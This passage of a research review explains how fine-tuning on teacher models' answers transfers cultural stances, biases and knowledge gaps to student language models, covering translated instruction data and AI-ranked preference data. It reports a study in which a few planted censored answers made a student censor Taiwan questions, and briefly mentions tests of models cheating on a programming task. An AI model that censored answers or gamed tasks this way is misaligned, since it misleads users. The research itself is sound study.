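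The 64.5% includes language errors, so it does not measure cultural mismatch alone. Correcting "summary" to "summarise" at the start of a request counts the same as replacing New York with Cairo, and the paper has no separate figures for the two kinds of change. Language errors may well account for most of the changes. Sahu and colleagues found little cultural content in OLMo 3's fine-tuning requests, although that dataset has far more mathematics than Alpaca.

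In the translated AlpaGasus, the most frequent places were the United States and New York, and the most frequent names were John and Mary. After the review, the top places were Yemen and Egypt, and the top names were Muhammad and Sarah. Yemen's prominence probably reflects who the reviewers were, since Egypt has far more people. Alyafeai and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers tended to choose the country where they were born or lived. Localisation by a dozen volunteers can therefore replace an American skew with a skew towards a few Arab countries.

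The country counts also show that translation can make content look local by accident. Most Arab countries had only about ten mentions in the translated data, but Sudan had many more because peanuts, a common ingredient in Alpaca's recipes, have an Arabic name that means "Sudanese bean". An automatic count of country names would therefore have counted a recipe for peanut butter cookies as Sudanese content.

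The reviewers paid much less attention to stances. In one published example, a company thanks an employee named John Smith for five years of service. The reviewer renamed him Saleh Muhammad and corrected the grammar, but kept the letter's praise for his dedication and his contributions to the company. In a letter of advice, the same kind of editing would leave the teacher model's stance in place. The team also avoided religious topics as too sensitive, so the dataset leaves out one of the main subjects on which countries differ in value surveys. The dataset is almost entirely in Modern Standard Arabic, while people in the region usually speak a dialect at home.

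### Did localisation change the student?

Alyafeai and colleagues then tested whether these changes affected a student model. They started with AceGPT-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA further pretrained on Arabic text, and trained one copy on CIDAR and another on the translated AlpaGasus. They compared both with AceGPT-7B-chat, the assistant that AceGPT's developers released after training it on 363,155 items.

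On a test of 100 multiple-choice questions about the Arab region, the CIDAR model scored higher than the model trained on the translated data, whether or not the prompt listed the answer options. AceGPT-7B-chat scored highest with the options listed, and the CIDAR model scored highest without them, both at 39%. With only 100 questions, that score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so small differences between the models could be due to chance.

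In the other test, the three models responded to 100 culturally relevant instructions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked the answers by how well they represented the Arab region. The CIDAR model came first more than half the time. That is a larger difference, but its reliability depends on whether an American model from 2023 can accurately judge how well answers represent the region. A model that often mentions Arab places and products could win even if native speakers found its answers clumsy.

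The design also doesn't isolate the effect of localisation. The CIDAR model was trained on 891 items about Arabic that the other copy lacked, and its training data had fewer language errors. A third copy, trained on data in which reviewers had corrected only the language, would have shown how much of the improvement came from cultural changes. One stated aim of *CIDAR-v2*, the repository for a second version of the dataset, is to fix the first version's problems.

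The sample answers in Alyafeai and colleagues' preprint suggest how the two models differ. Asked for a head covering, the model trained on translated data suggested hats, a shawl, a cap and a helmet, while the CIDAR model described the shemagh, a headscarf worn by men in much of the region. Asked for the name of a perfume brand, the translated-data model proposed the English pun "Scentiments" and the CIDAR model an Arabic name, Al-Aseel. Asked for condolences on the death of a friend's father, the translated-data model offered sympathy and help, while the CIDAR model asked God to have mercy on the father and used the traditional formula "we belong to God and to Him we return". The last difference goes beyond names and objects, because a religious formula expresses an attitude to death as well as following a custom.

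The more local answers were not always more accurate. When asked how "our language" arose, the model trained on translated data gave a general account of how human language evolved. The CIDAR model's answer was correctly about Arabic, but it dated the language's emergence to the seventh century, although some Arabic inscriptions are several centuries older. Training a small model on ten thousand items can lead it to assume an Arab setting without making its answers about that setting reliable.

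### Native against translated instruction data

Translated data might do little harm if, as some researchers argue, fine-tuning mainly teaches a model how to format and phrase an answer, while its knowledge comes from pretraining. A student model could then learn the form of a good answer from a translated Thanksgiving toast without its answers becoming more American in content.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, tested this with eight base models: Llama 2 7B, two sizes of Google's Gemma and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. They trained separate copies of each model in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The native data came from Aya, a dataset for which volunteers wrote and edited requests and answers in their own languages. For comparison, they translated the same number of items from Aya's English portion, once with Google Translate and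 once with Command R, a language model from Cohere. The datasets were small, with 3,854 items in Spanish, 3,944 in Chinese and only 423 in Russian.

The results depended heavily on the test. These are the scores for Qwen 1.5 7B:

| Test | Where the questions came from | Native data | Command R translation | Google translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU, multiple-choice exams | Chinese | 72.3 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
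| TyDi QA, questions about articles | Russian | 37.0 | 34.2 | 27.2 |
| XQuAD, answers taken from a passage | English, translated | 34.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 |
| MT-MMLU, multiple-choice exams | English, translated | 50.2 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | English, translated | 40.9 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| 50 open-ended questions, scored from 50 to 250 | English, translated | 187.5 | 137.2 | 132.7 |

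Gemma 7B scored only 0.4 points higher on CMMLU when trained on native data than when trained on Command R's translation, and it scored 0.8 points higher on TyDi QA with the translation. But native data usually led to higher scores on the tests written in Chinese and Russian, and nearly every model scored much higher with it on XQuAD.

A native dataset differs from a translated one because it has no translation errors and its writers ask about different things. Chen and colleagues separated these two differences by translating the native Russian and Chinese data into English and back. The result had been translated twice but still covered the subjects that Russian and Chinese speakers had chosen.

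On CMMLU, the round-trip data beat the data translated from English in all ten comparisons (five models and two translators). Averaged over both translators and the four models that also have published scores for the native data, native data beat translated English data by 2.5 points, and round-trip data beat it by 1.4. By this rough calculation, slightly more than half of the advantage of native data came from what the Chinese volunteers wrote about, and the rest from the absence of translation errors. The calculation probably underestimates the share due to subject matter, because the round trip adds more errors than a single translation.

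The Russian results were less clear. Round-trip data won six of the ten comparisons on TyDi QA, and some of the losses were large, which isn't surprising with only 423 training items. The subject matter of the Chinese and English data may also differ in ways unrelated to culture, such as the proportion of factual questions. Even so, this experiment is the best evidence from the period that a student model can lose something specific to a culture when its instruction data come from English, even if the translation is good.

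What the student lost was knowledge, or the ability to use it. None of these tests measured stances.

### How translated tests can hide the difference

MMLU is a collection of exam questions written in English, some of them on US history. Native and translated training data gave similar results on MT-MMLU, a machine-translated version of MMLU. Suppose that translated instruction data make a student model slightly better at questions about the United States and slightly worse at questions about China. A test translated from English would show the gain but not the loss. Developers who translate both their training data and their tests may therefore conclude that translation does no harm.

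The test is limited by its choice of questions, so translating it better doesn't help. Chen and colleagues compared MT-MMLU with a version of the same questions by professional human translators and got nearly the same scores from both.

Translated tests can also show the difference between native and translated training data. Two of the largest differences were on XQuAD and the open-ended questions, both translated from English. These tests require the model to write an answer rather than choose one, so Chen and colleagues conclude that either a native origin or a written answer can reveal the effect. The open-ended questions don't entirely support this. Native training data had no advantage when the questions came from native speakers. When Command R+ rather than GPT-4 Turbo scored the answers to the translated questions, the advantage was small and limited to the larger models. Part of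 the result therefore depends on which model judges the answers.

Chen and colleagues also found that, on tests with written answers, the advantage of native data over translated data was greater for models that scored higher. They suggest that weak models make so many other mistakes that the type of data hardly matters. However, they correlated the native-data score with the difference between that score and the translated-data score. Any random error that raises the native-data score also raises the difference, so some correlation would appear even if there were no real relationship.

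Training settings can also hide the difference. When Chen and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, to a hundredth of its original value, the differences on CMMLU nearly disappeared. Qwen 1.5 7B scored 72.0 with native data and 71.9 with either translation. They recommend the lower rate to limit the harm from translated data. The differences probably shrank because the model barely changed from its base model, in which case it would also have learned less from good data. Results on XQuAD support this explanation. The lower rate removed almost all of the difference there, but it also reduced Llama 2 7B's score with native data from 30.3 to 18.5.

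The datasets described earlier have mostly been evaluated with translated tests. Devine tested models trained on Tagengo, using English chat questions that others had translated into five languages. On the Japanese version, a model trained on all 74 languages scored 6.56 out of 10, and one trained only on the Japanese data scored 6.24. This suggests that training on many languages improves general ability in Japanese. Because the questions came from English, the test doesn't show whether the multilingual model is worse than the Japanese-only model at questions about Japan.

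Li and colleagues did include a native test of high-school exam questions from 16 languages. On the social science questions, LLaMA 13B's score rose from 32.8% to 39.2% after training on Bactrian-X. Training on translated requests can therefore be much better than no training in a language, even when native data would be better still. For a group that has no native data, the comparison with no training matters more.

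Chen and colleagues ran these experiments in April 2024, with models that are now several generations old. Later work cited in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) found that models trained on translated instruction data develop weaker preferences for natural and idiomatic language. This is consistent with the view that translated data affects the models trained on it, but the finding concerns how they write and doesn't show that they absorb American content or values.

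### Translationese

Translationese is the set of traits that distinguish translated text from text originally written in the same language. Martin Gellerstam introduced the term in 1986 in a study of Swedish novels translated from English. Translations tend to use simpler and more conventional language, spell out what the original left implicit, and keep traces of the source language's grammar. Machine translation reduces the variety of words further. A simple classifier can often detect that a text is a translation and identify its source language.

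Kunz tested what a model learns from such text. Training data is usually translated from English, but this experiment used text translated into English, because English has the best tests. Google's Gemma 3 27B had translated web pages from 24 languages, including Swedish, Arabic, Tamil and Zulu. Kunz trained a separate small model, with 125 million parameters, from scratch on each language's translations, and another on web pages first written in English. The main comparison used one gigabyte of text per model, though five of the languages had less.

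One test measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair where the other was ungrammatical. The model trained on native English did so about three quarters of the time. Among the 19 models trained on a full gigabyte of translations, scores ranged from 69% for Javanese to 74% for Swedish. Scores tended to be higher when the source language's sentence structure was more similar to that of English (correlation 0.61).

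Kunz also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. On English web pages, the model trained on native English had a perplexity of 15.3, and the next best, trained on translations from Swedish, had 21.0. Models also predicted translations from another language somewhat better when that language was similar in structure to their own source language. The correlations were weak (about −0.25 and −0.23 at the two data sizes), but they suggest that each source language leaves its own pattern in the English text, and that models trained on that text learn it.

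This work examines language, and Kunz says that it did not cover cultural knowledge, names or social conventions, and that translated text inherits these from its source. The perplexity results probably still reflect some of this inherited content. A model trained on translated Tamil web pages has seen less about American shops and sports teams, so it would predict American web pages less well even if the translations read like native English.

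Nearly all the models had unusual difficulty predicting the Telugu translations. Kunz found 45,654 mentions of people in a ten-megabyte sample of them, against 24,694 in the English web pages. Models trained on translations from Kannada and Tamil, which are spoken in neighbouring parts of India, predicted them better. Kunz suggests that shared names and cultural vocabulary may be the reason. If so, South Indian content passed through translation into English and then into the student models.

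Better translation would help with only part of the problem. In Kunz's experiment, translation quality was the strongest predictor of perplexity, so better translation should produce student models with a better command of the language. But a more accurate translation would still keep the cultural content of the source text, such as the turkey and the advice to the teenagers in the Thanksgiving toast.

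## How fine-tuning on a teacher's answers shifts a student's values

The experiments on native and translated instruction data measured what student models know, but did not show whether fine-tuning also changes their stances. There is reason to expect that it does, because supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of whatever text the dataset contains. The calculation is the same for a fact, such as the boiling point of water, as for advice, such as telling a daughter to ignore her parents.

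### The fine-tuning loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the standard loss for supervised fine-tuning as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a request, $y$ is the teacher's answer to it in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a student with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that answer. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset. The loss is low when the student is likely to write what the teacher wrote.

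Suppose a teacher answers the same request many times and gives answer $y$ with probability $q(y)$, while the student gives it probability $p(y)$. The average loss on that request is

$$-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)=H(q)+D(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term, $H(q)$, measures how varied the teacher's answers are and does not depend on the student. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence used in the survey similarity scores, which reaches its minimum of zero only when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher. Training can therefore reduce the loss on this request only by bringing the student's distribution closer to the teacher's.

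In an invented example, a teacher is asked whether a country should admit more immigrants. It supports the idea in 60% of its answers, stays neutral in 30% and opposes it in 10%. The student starts at 30%, 40% and 30%. With logarithms to base 2, the student's loss is 1.61, and it would fall to 1.30 if the student matched the teacher exactly. A student that overshot, supporting the idea 98% of the time and splitting the rest evenly, would have a loss of 2.68, because it would give almost no probability to the neutral and opposing stances, which make up 40% of the data.

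If the student has one adjustable score for each stance, a training step changes each score in proportion to the teacher's share minus the student's. At the start, this difference is +0.3 for support, −0.1 for neutral and −0.2 for oppose. The changes are largest at first and shrink as the student's shares approach the teacher's.

In practice, developers stop after a few passes through the data, so the student usually ends up between its base model and the teacher. The argument also covers only requests in the data. The formula doesn't determine how the student generalises to other requests.

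The training loss does not separate a teacher's skill from its leanings. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), a paper on student-teacher training in general, notes that a student can do better when trained on a teacher's outputs than on the original data, because the teacher smooths out random errors. But the teacher's systematic errors remain and can make the student worse.

### Native data and sampling temperature

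Suppose now that the teacher writes only a share $\lambda$ of the answers and that native writers, whose stances have the distribution $r$, write the rest. The loss is lowest when

$$p=\lambda q+(1-\lambda)r$$

Suppose native writers support more immigration in 20% of their answers, stay neutral in 30% and oppose it in 50%. If they write a tenth of the training answers, the student's target is 56% support, 30% neutral and 14% oppose, which is close to the teacher's own 60%, 30% and 10%. Support remains the student's most common stance until native writers supply more than 62.5% of the answers.

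This formula assumes the student can't distinguish the two kinds of example. If the native answers are in Yoruba and the teacher's are in English, the student may learn a different distribution for each language. Only answers relevant to the question count. If the native half of a dataset consisted of recipes, the student's stance on immigration could still come entirely from the teacher's answers.

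Temperature, a setting used when a model writes, can make the lean much stronger. A temperature of $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are, and lower temperatures favour the likeliest option. This is what happens to the example (figures are percentages for support, neutral and oppose):

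| Native share of the answers | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 30, 10 | 78, 20, 2 | 97, 3, 0 |
| 10% | 56, 30, 14 | 74, 21, 5 | 96, 4, 0 |
| 50% | 40, 30, 30 | 47, 26, 26 | 68, 16, 16 |
| 80% | 28, 30, 42 | 23, 26, 51 | 10, 14, 76 |

With no native data, a stance that the student favoured 60% of the time appears in nearly all its answers at a temperature of 0.2. With half native data, the student's probabilities only modestly favour support, but support still appears in two thirds of the answers. Real models apply the temperature to each word or part of a word, so these figures are exact only if the first word settles the stance, as "yes" or "no" would.

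A low temperature can also suppress less common stances earlier, when the teacher generates the data. If 97% of the answers in the dataset then express support, the student learns 97% as its ordinary probability of support, and setting its temperature to 1 won't restore the other stances.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured this kind of loss in variety. Models received short descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents in twelve countries and predicted each person's answers to six questions. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the people's answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of 1.22 after pretraining alone. The Allen Institute for AI built an assistant, Tulu 3, from that model. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the ratio was 0.59, while accuracy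 had risen by only 0.9 percentage points.

Some of the original variety was probably random error, since a model that guesses also gives varied answers. But the pretrained model's answers matched the human distributions more closely than any other model's in the study. For two models that Ziaei trained further on survey answers, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 restored almost no variety (0.50 to 0.51 and 0.62 to 0.65), so the narrowing came from what they had learned. The more accurate of the two kept only 11% of the human spread for Nigeria, compared with 70% to 87% for the rich Western countries. Ziaei didn't vary who wrote the fine-tuning answers, so how much of the narrowing came from teacher models is unknown.

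### The *Value Drifts* experiments

Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' stances throughout fine-tuning. They started with PRISM, a collection of 8,100 value-related prompts from people in 75 countries. They reworded the prompts as questions, sorted them by topic and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, religion and the death penalty.

Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the team averaged these probabilities over all answers on each topic. "Neutral" covers both balanced answers and answers that avoid taking a position. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's labels by hand and agreed with 92% of them. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the same label in 93% of 25,000 cases.

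The students were two sizes of Llama 3 and two of Qwen 3, all pretrained but not fine-tuned. The team trained one copy of each on the English part of WildChat, about 256,000 examples, and another on Alpaca, about 47,000. OpenAI models generated the answers in both datasets.

On immigration, training the smaller Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training a second copy on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues found that WildChat also made students more neutral on the other topics, while Alpaca made them more supportive. Because both copies in each pair started from the same base model, pretraining can't explain the difference between them.

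The changes also came early. The Llama model's neutral share on WildChat was close to its peak after 9% of the training, or about 64,000 examples. This was roughly the first point the team could check, because they saved a copy of the model only every 500 steps out of about 6,000, so the change may have happened even earlier. Later preference optimisation on two widely used datasets left these stances mostly in place.

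A larger and more recent comparison also points to supervised fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* tested versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but none of the later stages. These versions closely matched the released models on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. Those are safety traits rather than cultural values, and Google DeepMind cautions against applying the finding to other model families.

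The stance measure in *Value Drifts* has the same weakness as political tests of pretrained models, since a model that gives no proper answer will probably count as neutral. Some of the shift towards support after training on Alpaca could therefore come from the student learning to answer at all. This would not explain why the WildChat copies became more neutral, or why the two copies ended up so far apart. The study also didn't compare the students' stances with those of any country's population, so it shows that stances can follow the training data, but not that a student moved towards American ones.

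### Separating the teacher from the requests

Bhatia and colleagues think the WildChat students became neutral because GPT-3.5, which they name as the source of the answers, tended to give neutral answers that resembled refusals. To check this, they searched both datasets for items similar to their test questions and had GPT-4o label the stance of each. Neutral items made up 72.3% of these matches in WildChat, while 67% of the matches in Alpaca were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat items examined more closely, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions, so much of what the students learned was probably to decline to answer.

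That fits their explanation, but the two datasets also differ in size and in their requests. WildChat is more than five times as large as Alpaca. Alpaca has many tasks like "Give three reasons why recycling matters", which a compliant teacher model would answer supportively whatever its usual stance, while WildChat's users were freer to ask for an opinion outright. The labels also covered whole conversations, including the user's own words.

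Researchers could settle the matter by keeping the requests fixed and changing the teacher. For *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) have already collected answers to WildChat's requests from more than 50 openly available models. A researcher could pick one teacher that usually takes sides and another that usually declines, train a student on each one's answers, and put the 550 questions to both students. Having GPT-3.5 answer Alpaca's requests would also test the idea. *Imprinting* (2026) already uses this design for a different trait, with three teachers answering identical sets of science and mathematics questions.

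### Passive inheritance

An earlier study did hold the requests constant, though it measured social bias and style rather than stances. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) had two teachers, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, answer Alpaca's 52,000 requests. They then trained both teachers and Llama 2 13B as students on each set of answers. They call the result "passive inheritance", meaning that a student's traits change even though nobody chose the data for that purpose.

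Answer length changed most. The table gives the average length in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

| Student | Before training | After Llama 2 7B's answers | After Mixtral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 197 | 191 | 330 |
| Llama 2 13B | 199 | 257 | 285 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 148 | 346 | 134 |

Students changed little when they learned from their own answers, as expected from the loss. But students that learned from another model wrote much longer answers than that model did. Llama 2 7B's average answer grew from 197 tokens to 330 after it learned from Mixtral, whose answers averaged 148. These averages come from 100 test requests that weren't in the training data, so Mixtral's training answers may have been longer. Even so, we can't assume that a student will always end up between its starting point and its teacher.

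The results on social bias are similarly mixed. One test, BBQ, uses questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer and measures how much a model relies on stereotypes, with zero meaning no bias. Mixtral scored higher than Llama 2 7B in all six categories reported. If students pick up bias from a teacher's answers, they should be more biased after learning from Mixtral than from Llama. By a count from the published scores, this happened in 13 of 18 comparisons (three students and six categories), against nine expected by chance. The comparisons aren't independent, so this is only modest evidence that the teacher matters.

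On nationality, the category closest to culture, Mixtral's score fell from 10.65 to 5.97 after training on answers from Llama 2 7B, which scored 1.88. It rose to 13.18 after Mixtral trained on its own answers. Other scores moved away from the teacher's. Llama 2 13B's disability bias rose from 7.71 to 13.88 after training on answers from Llama 2 7B, which scored 5.66.

Toxicity rose in five of the six combinations. Mixtral's toxicity score, based on the worst of 25 responses to a provocative prompt, rose from 65 to 87 out of 100 after it learned from a teacher that scored 72. Mixtral can't have got all of that increase from the teacher. Shimabucoro and colleagues cite an earlier explanation, that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks makes a model forget some of its safety training.

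*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher gave stereotyped answers to ordinary prompts 10.50% of the time, against 4.91% for comparable assistants. It suggests that the teacher may have passed on or amplified the bias, but if the models forgot their safety training, that could have the same effect.

Shimabucoro and colleagues also used the students as judges, asking them to pick the better of two answers. The percentages are how often each judge agreed with human raters, picked the longer answer and picked an answer from the Mixtral family:

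| Judge | Agreed with people | Picked the longer answer | Picked a Mixtral-family answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, after Mixtral's answers | 56.5 (+4.6) | 64.4 (+3.5) | 54.9 (+2.3) |
| Mixtral, after Llama 2 7B's answers | 57.4 (−9.9) | 68.2 (−0.3) | 55.4 (−3.5) |

Each student came to favour its teacher's family slightly more, and agreement between pairs of models rose by as much as 13 percentage points. The students may have picked up this preference from their teachers, or their ability to judge answers may have changed. Mixtral is the stronger model, so a student that became a better judge would choose its answers more often, and one that became a worse judge would choose them less often. The changes in agreement with people also fit this second explanation. The base model influenced these preferences more than the training data did.

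### How few examples a stance can need

A student may pick up little of its teacher's stance on a topic if the training prompts rarely raise that topic. *R1dacted* (2025) examines DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, using 10,030 English questions that R1 either refuses to answer or meets with a stock reply favourable to China. DeepSeek had also released six smaller students, which were Qwen and Llama models trained on about 800,000 examples from R1. These students gave censored replies to between 0.15% and 0.30% of the same questions.

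The study then added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a small Qwen model on the combined set. With 10 such answers, the student censored its answers to 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5%, and its scores in mathematics and science were largely unaffected. Censorship of other sensitive topics rose as well.

R1's stock replies are unusually easy to copy because they are so alike. When the researchers replaced 10 of them with a single fixed refusal, the student's rate rose from 82% to 98.5%. Similarity may also explain why WildChat's many refusals affected students so early in training. Individualist advice comes in many more forms, so a student might need far more examples to learn it.

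The low rates in DeepSeek's own students are rates of open censorship, so those students could still have picked up subtler leanings. Some later studies, including *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), report that students can learn a teacher's value preferences even from data with no opinion questions.

### Bias inheritance

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind Bactrian-X, replaced 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of a student's training data with synthetic examples and measured the effects. The cultural experiments covered Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish cultures and used 2,833 survey items from GlobalOpinionQA as the real data.

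The main student, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, wrote its own synthetic data, so the experiments don't test what happens when a student learns from another model. The researchers used prompts to induce the cultural bias. Some prompts told the model to answer as a person influenced by a culture such as Spanish or Arabic, while others gave it a typical name or asked it to compare two people. The synthetic answers mixed the model's idea of what people in each culture think with what people had really said. That idea was less accurate for the Arabic and Chinese cultures than for the Portuguese and Spanish ones.

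After training, the student wrote stories about characters with names from each culture, and Li and colleagues counted the negative adjectives. For Spanish names, the share of negative adjectives fell at every level of synthetic data. For Arabic names, it rose noticeably when 20% or 50% of the data was synthetic. They suspect that pretraining text portrays Spanish culture more favourably and that the synthetic data strengthened associations the model already had.

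Hiring decisions showed a similar contrast in separate experiments on gender, which used short biographies of people in six professions as training data. The researchers gave the student eight names, a man's and a woman's from each culture, said that the candidates had similar qualifications, and asked it to choose one. After training on partly synthetic biographies, the student chose Spanish names more often, especially men's, and Arabic names less often. The effect was largest when the prompts for the synthetic biographies mentioned neither gender nor culture.

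The direction of these changes is hard to predict from the data. With those neutral prompts, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men for most of the professions, yet training on synthetic biographies generally raised the salaries it recommended for men more than those for women. GPT-4o-mini, trained on a much larger set with 50% synthetic data, instead favoured women in both hiring and salaries. Four Qwen models behaved like Llama, while a student distilled from DeepSeek's R1 behaved more like GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini's earlier training for fairness explains its result. If so, self-generated data can amplify a developer's corrections as well as stereotypes.

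### When students become teachers

Li and colleagues also repeated the training over several rounds. They used the biographies again, with half of each round's data real and half synthetic, and prompts that asked for the biography of a dentist or a professor. Over the rounds, the student chose Arabic candidates less and less often, a statistically clear fall (p = 0.0035), and Spanish candidates more often, though that rise was borderline (p = 0.0506). Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women. The student also became worse at identifying both men's and women's professions from their biographies.

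The loss helps explain when such growth should occur. If a model trains on its own answers to the same requests, sampled at a temperature of 1, the teacher's and student's distributions are identical, so training doesn't pull the student in any direction on average. Chance can still shift the data a little each time. A steady drift requires something that makes the training answers differ from the model's usual ones, such as a special prompt, a filter or a low temperature.

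Suppose the invented teacher that supports more immigration 60% of the time writes at a temperature of 0.5. A student that learns its answers perfectly will support more immigration 78% of the time. If that student writes the data for a second one at the same temperature, support rises to 94%, and a third student trained the same way reaches 99.6%. Opposition falls from 10% to 2% after one generation and to less than 0.1% after two. So if a Vietnamese assistant that learned from an American model later writes the training data for a Lao one, a minority view in the original teacher's answers might almost disappear, even if nobody along the way objected to it.

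*A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) reviews research on repeated training that found the same order of events. When a model learns from its own output, the rarest content disappears first and quality declines afterwards. Adding to the older data each time, instead of replacing it, can prevent the collapse.

Fresh native data can reverse the drift in the example. If native writers with the stances given earlier supply half the answers in every generation, support falls from 49% in the first student to 43% in the second and 36% in the third. Opposition rises from 26% to 34% and then 42%, overtaking support in the third.

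Yet the bias grew in Li and colleagues' rounds even though half of the data was real. This is probably because the real biographies contained no hiring decisions or recommended salaries that could have corrected the student's choices. A regional developer could have the same problem when adding native recipes and exam questions to a teacher's advice on marriage.

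## What AI-ranked preference data adds

Developers of open models often use preference optimisation data in which a teacher model has marked the better answer to each request. A teacher that only ranks other models' answers can still influence the student, because it decides which answers the student should favour.

### How UltraFeedback was made

UltraFeedback is one of the most widely used sets of this kind. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it to replace human raters, who were too slow and expensive for open projects. They collected 63,967 requests: 20,000 from ShareGPT, 10,000 each from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat (a set of synthetic conversations), and the rest from FLAN and two sets of questions that test truthfulness.

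Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each request. The pool consisted of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Bard and 14 open models, including Alpaca. Each model also received a short principle to follow, such as being honest. The team wrote one principle for each quality it wanted, and GPT-4 used each one as an example to write ten more.

GPT-4 then read the four answers side by side, scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a written reason for every score. Honesty here means expressing as much uncertainty as the answer's accuracy warrants. Developers commonly turn the scores into pairs by taking the highest-scoring answer as "chosen" and drawing one of the other three at random as "rejected". *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which describes this step, points out that training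 on these pairs is a form of distillation from stronger models rather than learning from human feedback.

### Where the ranker's values can enter

None of the four criteria mentions the user's culture. Suppose the woman in Lagos whose parents object to her fiancé gets two answers, one telling her to decide for herself and the other suggesting that she ask a respected uncle to speak to her parents. Both follow the instruction and neither is false, so the ranking depends mostly on which advice GPT-4 rates as more helpful.

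Picking the best of four answers can make a minority stance the majority one among the chosen answers. Suppose 30% of the answers in the pool tell a woman to decide for herself, and the ranker always puts such an answer first. At least one of four randomly drawn answers will take that stance in $1-0.7^4$, or 76%, of cases, so 76% of the chosen answers will take it, but only about 15% of the rejected ones. If the ranking didn't depend on stance, both figures would be 30%. Real rankings also depend on accuracy and style, so the effect should be smaller. If all four answers tell her to decide for herself, the chosen one will too.

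GPT-4 also ranked some of its own answers. If every model was equally likely to be drawn, GPT-4 wrote one of the four answers for about 24% of the requests. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found models unfairly favour text they generated themselves. Where that happens, the ranker's own stances enter the data in a second way, through its preference for its own answers.

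### Preference data in other languages

Developers of assistants in other languages often translate UltraFeedback. *Adapting LLMs to Hebrew* (2024) reports that the makers of DictaLM 2.0 translated the whole paired version into Hebrew with their own base model. *CARE* (2025) lists translations into Arabic and Chinese. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) used a chat version of GPT-5 to translate 3,000 of the pairs into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali.

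Translated preference pairs can make a model more useful. In *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024), training on a Basque translation of UltraFeedback raised a Basque assistant's share of correct answers by 7 percentage points. But the labels still record which English answer GPT-4 scored higher. Nobody has asked whether Basque speakers would rank the two answers the same way.

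Other developers rank new answers. The maker of the Dutch model *GEITje 7B Ultra* (2024) used a rating prompt to build a Dutch version of UltraFeedback and had access to GPT-4 for creating the data. In *Are You Sure?* (2024), a follow-up to Tagengo, Devine ranked answers from several models in many languages. GPT-4 wrote more of the chosen answers than any other model. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Starling, an open model trained with GPT-4's rankings, wrote the vast majority of the rejected ones. A student model trained on these pairs learns to favour the traits that distinguish GPT-4's answers from the others, which could include the stance GPT-4's answers take.

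Some methods favour English without any ranker. As *CM-Align* (2025) explains, the student can translate its own English answer into another language, then label the translation as chosen and the answer it first wrote in that language as rejected. If the student gives more deferential family advice in Korean than in English, this trains it to give the less deferential advice in Korean too. *CM-Align* argues that these labels are unreliable, but on grounds of quality, not culture.

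### Why DPO needs a difference in stance

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a common way to train on such pairs. Bhatia and colleagues give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

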